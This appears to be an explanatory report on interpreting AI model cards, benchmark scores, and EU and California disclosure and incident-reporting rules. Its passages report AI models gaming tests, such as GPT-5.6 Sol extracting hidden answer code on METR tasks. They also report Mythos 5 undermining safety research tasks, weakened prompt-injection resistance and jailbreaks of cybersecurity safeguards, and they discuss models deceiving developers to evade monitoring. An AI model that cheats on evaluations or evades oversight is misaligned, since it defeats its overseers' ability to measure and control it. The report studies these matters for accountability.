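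This is a good argument for readers who want to know how the model will perform in OpenAI's products. It is weaker for comparing developers, because other companies' models can also improve with a better harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's official test, but Strands Agents claims to have reached 99.95% with the same model and its own harness. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, and Strands Agents' harness may differ from OpenAI's in other ways. Still, anyone who uses the 99.9% figure for Astra should compare it only with results from similarly favourable set-ups.

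ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set.

ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes. Published figures can also change. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered metrics. The hallucination rate listed for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, and the FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run. This could explain some of the changes, but readers can't tell which unless OpenAI explains each revision beside the figure.

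### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR, which also tested Opus 5.5, measures how long a task a model can handle, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an 11-hour horizon may take much less than 11 hours to finish an 11-hour task.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

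| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure can make a model look less capable than it is, because it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

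The 11.3-hour figure is the one to compare with other models' results, because it comes from METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that result about level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and its standard rule probably lowered Sol's result more than those of models that cheated less. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced a different score even under the same rule.

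News reports mostly gave the range. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave both ends and METR's warning. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained all three treatments and added that the result doesn't show that Sol can reliably do 270 hours of human work. A reader who needs a single number should use 11.3 hours, with its interval.

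METR judged that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. METR conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

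### Few tests in common

ARC-AGI-3 at least gives developers a shared test. Campsie and colleagues found that two releases can each have long tables of results but share "relatively little clean, head-to-head evidence". Some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a few. Even when two cards include the same test, the developers may have used different subsets of tasks, effort settings or harnesses.

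Campsie and colleagues don't blame developers for creating their own tests. Many do so because existing tests no longer measure what concerns them. Old tests also stop being useful when most models score near the maximum. But each replacement makes it harder to compare a new model with earlier ones.

### Biology tests at nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's index makes it possible to check how much developers' tests overlap in one domain. The Summer 2026 edition lists the dangerous-capability tests that nine developers reported for their main models. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover Fable 5 or Astra. Five developers gave details of biology tests:

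| Developer and model | Main biology tests | Comparisons | Pages cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Expert red teaming, long virology tasks, Virology Capabilities Test, evading DNA screening, biological sequence design | Experts and other models | 11 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Virology troubleshooting, ProtocolQA, tacit knowledge, TroubleshootingBench, protein and DNA design | 19 PhD-level experts on ProtocolQA, 12 on TroubleshootingBench | 8 |
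| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | LAB-Bench, Virology Capabilities Test, open-ended questions, expert-designed scenarios, early results of a laboratory trial | Information on the web, for the expert scenarios | 5, in two documents |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scientific knowledge, fixing laboratory problems, scientific tasks for agents | Other models | 19 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | General knowledge, faulty laboratory protocols, scientific papers, genetic cloning, Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | Humans and other models | 2 |

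The index found no details of biology tests for DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3.

OpenAI gives the most specific human baselines. For example, TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Anthropic describes its tools and scoring guides, and tested several versions of the model, including helpful-only ones. Meta ran its most sensitive tests of Muse Spark on an isolated computer cluster without outside tools, and describes the results as lower-bound estimates. Comparing them with the results of a model that had tools would therefore be unfair to Muse Spark. Google DeepMind changed its model after the final round of safety tests, though it described the changes.

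The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 table shows how quickly the tests change. It lists six biology tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only three of them appear in the list for Opus 4.7. OpenAI kept more of its tests between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so its progress is easier to follow. Meta said it tested Llama 4 for help with weapons but gave no method, whereas its report on Muse Spark has 19 pages on chemical and biological risks.

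The institute's panel of experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four companies an F. These grades cover six subjects, including outside testing and rewards for finding bugs, so they don't rank the biology tests. Each reviewer could also decide how much weight to give the different subjects.

### One virology test in two answer formats

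The Virology Capabilities Test is the closest thing to a shared biology test. It comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all used some form of it, but the form affects both the models' scores and how they compare with experts' scores.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines results for two OpenAI models, o3 and the older o1. In its o3 card, OpenAI reported that both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer to each question. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which a model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden the improvement, perhaps because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure.

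SecureBio's human experts took the harder version, so comparing their scores with a model's score on the easier version makes the model look better. Reed and colleagues made this kind of comparison themselves when they added expert scores to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card's chart to show how the card could be clearer. They concluded that the model beat experts on three of six tests. As they acknowledge in the caption, their virology comparison used the experts' scores on the harder version and the model's score on the easier one.

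Secondary summaries can also disagree about what a card contains. The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 table lists human and expert baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry tests, but Reed and colleagues found that Google compared those results only with earlier Gemini models. The institute may have meant the experts' qualitative assessments, or used a different version of the card. A reviewer should check the card itself before recording a human baseline.

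### What the STREAM standard asks for

Reed and colleagues scored the cards against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer should report |
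| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would indicate a dangerous capability |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and how the testers graded them |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version and active safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How the testers recruited human participants |
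| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by a model, so at most 23 usually apply to a single test. The first version covers only benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, and excludes expert red teaming and trials with human participants. It also assesses only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could score full marks for clearly describing a poor test.

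Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time:

| Card | Criteria at least partly met |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on ProtocolQA, 8 of 22 on long-form biology questions |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

When the researchers took the best example of each criterion from the three cards, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully. Developers could therefore improve their reporting a lot by copying one another. On the virology test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. None of the cards met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to get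 the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would have changed the conclusion.

The scores are useful as a list of gaps, but they give little evidence of which developer reports best today. The cards date from spring 2025, and the three researchers think reporting has become more detailed over time. All three also helped write the standard. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them, and warn that other people could reasonably score some criteria differently.

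Developers have reasons to leave some of this information out. A detailed account of how to get dangerous answers from a model could help an attacker, and a published question could end up in a later model's training data. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, suggests sharing in-depth methods for biology tests only within trusted networks, while publishing the research question and the results of public benchmarks. SecureBio reports only summary statistics from its private tests, so that developers can't train their models to do well on particular tasks.

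STREAM proposes that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent third party and publish that party's statement about them. This protects the information and still gives readers some assurance. It wouldn't justify leaving out harmless facts, such as the size of a test. Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW found that OpenAI's Astra card doesn't give the number of items in the company's internal hallucination test. Reporting that number is a basic STREAM criterion, although the test is outside the standard's current scope.

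### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 card

Even when developers report their tests well, outsiders can't repeat all of them. Simula couldn't independently reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some depended on Anthropic's own test software or scoring methods, and others on large computing budgets or settings that ordinary customers couldn't use.

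The researchers found similar practices in the OpenAI and Google cards they examined. They judged that Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. But they criticised Anthropic for omitting some details about contamination that it had disclosed in earlier cards.

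Simula's strongest criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety under a "reassuring headline". Anthropic's card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute showing that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to undermine safety research tasks. Simula also found that the model had become less effective at resisting prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page redirect it, and at handling self-harm. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

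Simula's summary gives only the ratio, so a reviewer should look up the rates behind the "seven times" figure before relying on it. A rise from 1% to 7% and a rise from 10% to 70% would both fit that figure but call for very different levels of concern.

Simula also objected to a background safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This appears to be the safeguard for work on developing language models, which Anthropic revised two days after publishing the card. Anthropic explains in the changelog that the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model and is the same kind of safeguard as Fable 5's others. Anthropic doesn't mention Simula there, and none of the three companies appears to have replied publicly to the analysis. Simula's criticism of this safeguard is therefore worth checking against the revised card, but its points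 about reproducibility and declining safety results don't depend on the change.

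## Checking a model release against European and American legal requirements

An outsider can check most of what California's SB 53 requires for a model release but little of what the EU Code of Practice requires, because the Code's signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office and seldom have to publish even a summary. Neither SB 53 nor the Code's safety commitments set a page limit or layout, so two developers can comply with both and still publish documents that are hard to compare.

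### The safety framework under the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides a signatory's safety and security duties into ten commitments. Commitment 1 covers the safety framework, Commitment 7 the Model Report, and Commitment 10 record-keeping and publication.

The framework has to describe how the developer assesses and reduces systemic risks. It must also include:

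- the points in a model's life at which the developer runs quick additional tests
- the risk tiers or other criteria that it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
- an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed
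- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks
- how the company updates the framework

The Code requires a developer to define its tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Some public frameworks use looser wording, such as "severe scale" in Google DeepMind's cyber threshold. If developers follow the Code closely, their thresholds should become easier to compare, at least for the AI Office.

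A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days.

After that, the developer has to reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the developer isn't following it. The assessment has to list and explain any failures to follow the framework. Each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog saying what changed and why.

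### The Model Report

The Model Report describes one model, or several if the developer can't explain their risks separately. Samwald and colleagues group its contents under five measures:

| Subject | What the developer has to provide |
| --- | --- |
| The model | Architecture, training, capabilities, expected uses, versions, intended behaviour and system prompt |
| Reasons for proceeding | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that case, and how the company made the decision |
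| Evidence and safeguards | Results of the risk assessment, all relevant test results, all safeguards and the limits of the safety measures, and an outline of development plans for the next six months |
| Outside reports | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons why no evaluator took part |
| Wider changes in risk | Findings that affect risk management more generally, such as a cheaper way to train capable models |

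For each relevant test, the developer must describe the tasks, the scoring and how the testers tried to get the model's best performance. It must compare the scores with human baselines where applicable, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office should therefore receive much of the evidence that Reed and colleagues found missing from public cards.

The developer must deliver the report by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A developer that uses this extension must immediately supply an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk. The AI Office may therefore have the developer's argument on launch day without most of the supporting test evidence.

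A signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include a serious incident, access to new tools, or better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model under the Code's criteria. At Anthropic's recent pace of releases, the six-month rule would probably matter less than the reports on new models.

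### Detail, length and publication under the Code

The detail in a signatory's documentation should be proportionate to the systemic risks at each stage of the model's life. Samwald and colleagues add that developers needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and the Model Report can refer to information that the AI Office already has. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail if they lack the capacity for more.

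Under this rule, a model close to a dangerous capability needs a thorough report, while a minor update to a well-tested model may need only a few pages and a reference to the earlier report. The developer makes the first judgement about what is proportionate, so a reviewer who finds a short document should look for the reason and check whether the earlier assessment covers the same capabilities, tools and safeguards.

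The ten commitments contain no template for the framework or the Model Report. The Code's separate transparency chapter includes a model form for technical documentation (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*, 2025). The AI Office could presumably offer a similar form for Model Reports without fixing how much a developer writes in each part.

Signatories have to publish a summary of the framework or Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published Model Report summary must describe, in general terms, the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

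Under Commitment 10, developers must also keep more detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. The AI Office can ask for these, but the public can't.

### Developers that didn't sign the Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act. According to UGGC Avocats, such a company can prove its compliance by other means, but the Commission has announced stricter checks for companies that don't sign.

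A reviewer therefore shouldn't mark Meta down for having no Model Report, but should ask whether Meta has shown the AI Office in another way that it tests its most advanced models, reduces their risks, reports serious incidents and protects the models from attack. Meta's public report on Muse Spark may contain some of this evidence, though only the AI Office can judge whether the whole submission is adequate.

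Signing doesn't settle the matter either. Despite the presumption of compliance, Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence.

Publishing a model's weights under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from the duties on systemic risk. The release date matters more, because the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and, according to Arab 48, models already on the market then have a transition period. A reviewer should check the date before treating an old model's sparse documentation as a breach.

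### The documents that SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had annual revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

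Only large developers have to publish a framework. In it, the company must describe how it:

1. uses national, international and industry standards
2. sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applies safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. uses third parties to assess the risks and safeguards
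6. updates the framework, and decides when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protects the weights of unreleased models
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. makes sure, through internal governance, that it carries out these processes
10. manages the risks from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

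Large developers have to review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain seven basic facts, such as the languages and types of output the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework.

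The statute allows a "larger document, including a system card or model card", to serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. The basic facts and the risk summaries are separate requirements, so a developer could apparently put them in two different documents.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't specify how detailed they should be. They are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't obtain them through a records request.

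Developers can remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements have a limited effect on transparency reports, because a developer writing a summary can leave out a detail instead of redacting it.

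A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents or failure to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they also have to publish the basic facts.

An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. The statute largely lets developers choose their own thresholds and tests, and it constrains them mainly by making their own frameworks binding.

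Future of Privacy Forum noted that New York was still considering its own law when California passed SB 53. WXXI News and Mondaq report that New York's RAISE Act now takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that developers must register from November 2026. A check of an earlier release can therefore leave out the act.

### The EU Code and SB 53 side by side

The table covers the Code's safety commitments and SB 53. The information in the EU column goes to the AI Office, and outsiders can see it only if the developer publishes it. The information in the SB 53 column is public, apart from redactions, unless the table marks it confidential.

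| Content | EU Code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Framework: measurable tiers, including one not yet reached | Framework: how the developer sets and assesses thresholds |
| Forecasts | Framework: when a model may pass the highest tier so far | Not required |
| Responsibility | Framework: who manages which risks | Framework: internal governance |
| Model description | Model Report: architecture, training, uses, versions, system prompt | Transparency report: release date, languages, output types, uses, restrictions |
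| Test results | Model Report: all relevant results, methods and samples | Transparency report: summary of assessments and results |
| Outside testers | Model Report: their available reports, or why none took part | Transparency report: how far they were involved |
| Safeguards | Model Report: all of them, with the limits of safety measures | Framework: general approach. Transparency report: steps taken for the model |
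| Decision to release | Model Report: full justification and how the company decided | Framework: how the developer reviews the evidence |
| Internal use | Model Report: including use in developing and overseeing other models | Framework: general approach. Risk summaries: confidential |
| Future plans | Model Report: outline for the next six months | Not required |
| Contact details | Not required for the public | Transparency report |
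| Regular review | Framework: every 12 months. Model Report: every six months for top models, with exceptions | Framework: every year. New transparency report after substantial changes |

The columns differ most on the decision to release a model. A signatory has to give the AI Office a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under SB 53, a large developer has to summarise its assessments and describe its process for reviewing them, but the statute doesn't explicitly require it to publish such an argument.

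A reviewer can use Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework to see how each developer understands its legal duties, if the framework was in force when the model was released. OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May.

### Checking the GPT-5.3-Codex card against SB 53

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, is a useful test case because a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the model. The next table compares OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) with the eleven items that the law requires a large developer to publish.

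| Required item | What the card contains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's website | OpenAI published the card on its own site | Found |
| Way to contact the developer | Nothing in the text | Check other pages |
| Release date | A publication date of 5 February 2026 | Found indirectly |
| Supported languages | Nothing in the text | Check other pages |
| Types of output | A description of a coding agent, but no list | Unclear |
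| Intended uses | Coding and long tasks with tools, and not conversation | Found |
| Restrictions on use | A ban on malicious hacking, and identity checks for frequent users of risky functions | Found |
| Catastrophic risk assessments | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Found |
| Results | Treated as High in the first two areas, below High in the third | Found |
| Outside evaluators | Irregular, Apollo Research, and US and UK government bodies | Found |
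| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards and a review by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Found, but in dispute |

The card contains all four risk summaries but lacks two of the basic facts and leaves a third unclear. OpenAI may have published those facts on another page, so the gaps don't show that it broke the law. The reviewer should record them as "not in the card" until they have searched OpenAI's other release documents.

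OpenAI gives far more detail on some subjects than a summary needs. Hired testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one part of the cybersecurity safeguards. They found six "universal jailbreaks", each of which got past it on all six harmful requests in the test. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. The hired testers used earlier models, so their results are better evidence about the safeguards than about GPT-5.3-Codex itself. A developer could probably omit figures like these and still satisfy the law.

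Several questions remain closed to an outsider:

- **Does SB 53 cover the model?** The card doesn't give the amount of computing used in training. OpenAI's claim to have complied suggests that it treated the model as covered.
- **Were the cybersecurity safeguards sufficient?** The card is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers.
- **How risky was OpenAI's own use of the model?** Any summary sent to the Office of Emergency Services is confidential.
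- **What did OpenAI tell the AI Office?** Any Model Report would contain more evidence, but the Code may not require OpenAI to publish even a summary.

The release decision is easier to trace. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI reports in the card that the group found the cybersecurity safeguards sufficient, but doesn't name the person who approved the release.

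### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation five days after the model's card came out. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The dispute is about the row for models with High cybersecurity capability in a table in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model might act against the company, for example by sabotaging research. The risks column describes a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions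 long enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

The Midas Project reads the wording as requiring the safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. In a note in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

The plain wording supports the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy, although it specifies the kind of deployment each safeguard applies to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

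But OpenAI's reading does explain why the safeguard is in the table, because the only risk in that row that clearly involves misalignment depends on autonomy. An earlier outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability but added "probably", so at least one careful reader was unsure before anyone had a reason to argue about this release.

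Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed grounds to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It told Fortune that indirect tests and expert judgement supported that conclusion. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove its case, since an earlier and weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

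The card contains evidence for and against long-horizon autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that this performance suggested better long-horizon autonomy. The US government's testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

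OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had the ability. A reviewer can reasonably criticise this choice without deciding whether it broke the law.

If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI's monitoring was probably not enough. The company monitored internal use of Codex through its standard software, but only after the model had acted. OpenAI wrote in the card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. Its defence therefore depends heavily on its reading of the framework.

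SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If a court preferred the other reading, OpenAI could therefore have breached the law even if it sincerely believed its own. Nolan reported that the penalties could run into millions of dollars, but SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, so a total that high would require more than one.

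The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remained unproven and the public had no ruling on what the framework meant.

By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but it had other reasons to change its practices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra.

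Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described SB 53 as a low bar because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary. This lets developers revise their plans as they learn more, but it also gives them a reason to write vaguely, since a company that promises specific safeguards is easier to sue than one that promises "appropriate" ones. The EU Code reduces this problem somewhat by requiring measurable risk tiers.

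A reviewer who finds ambiguous wording should write down each plausible reading and what it would require of the developer. If the developer's actions satisfy every reading, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that release. If they satisfy only one, as in this case, the reviewer should look for any explanation the developer published before the release. OpenAI published its explanation in the release card itself. The statute leaves open whether a clarification like that counts as a material change, which would require a new framework within 30 days.

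### How regulators have reviewed developers so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, these rules already applied, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

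The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. The safety requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The copyright requests went to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office about compliance.

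Reports disagree about how many companies received each kind of request. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright requests. The Commission gave the same figure on 1 September for requests on both subjects, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures.

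Mondaq's account is the most specific because it explains why the companies in the larger group received requests. If it is correct, probably far fewer than 30 companies had to answer safety questions, since few develop the most advanced models. It would be safer to say that the Commission contacted more than 30 companies in total than that it is reviewing the safety of more than 30.

It is also unclear which companies the Commission asked for information. The cash.ch headline *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic, while Arab 48 writes that the Commission hasn't disclosed any names. Boursorama quotes a Commission spokesman as saying only that the Commission was in close contact with both companies about their recent incidents.

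A request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations and could restrict or recall a model in an extreme case. Inadequate safety measures can lead to a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch.

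Some of the safety questions overlap with a Model Report, which should already cover independent evaluations. The AI Office may have sent these questions to companies that hadn't signed the Code, or it may have wanted more than the signatories had supplied. The Commission hasn't published the questions or the replies, so outsiders can't tell which.

The Signatory Taskforce works on shared interpretations of the Code's terms. Agreement on when publication is "necessary" would especially help outside reviewers, because they would then know when to expect a public summary.

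People who suspect a breach can also contact the AI Office directly. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a complaint tool and a separate tool for whistleblowers, both with confidentiality protections. A reviewer who finds a contradiction in a developer's public documents could use the complaint tool to report it to officials who can request the developer's confidential documents.

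By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. If the legislature changes them, which companies have to publish these documents could also change.

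## Comparing incident notices

Two developers can report similar incidents weeks apart and both be on time, because the laws differ in which incidents they cover and when the reporting period starts. Developers send many notices to governments confidentially, so outsiders see only some of them.

### What counts as a reportable incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report these incidents to the AI Office. *Recital 115* (ai-act-law.eu) applies this duty to incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, so an incident during testing can count.

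The Code of Practice sets the deadlines for companies that have signed it. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the final text on an unofficial website. A signatory has to send its first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights by a person or by the model itself
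- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights

The Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, although the Act's definition doesn't mention them. But the Code also adopts the Act's definitions wherever they exist, so it is unclear whether the five-day deadline applies to every serious breach or only to those that also caused one of the harms in the Act. Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, need no separate report, and signatories mention them only if they seem connected to a serious incident.

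California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature limits to four cases:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
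4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

A cyberattack that cost its victims $10 million and injured nobody would probably be reportable only under the fourth case. That case covers a model deceiving its own developer, so deceiving an outsider wouldn't be enough by itself to meet it.

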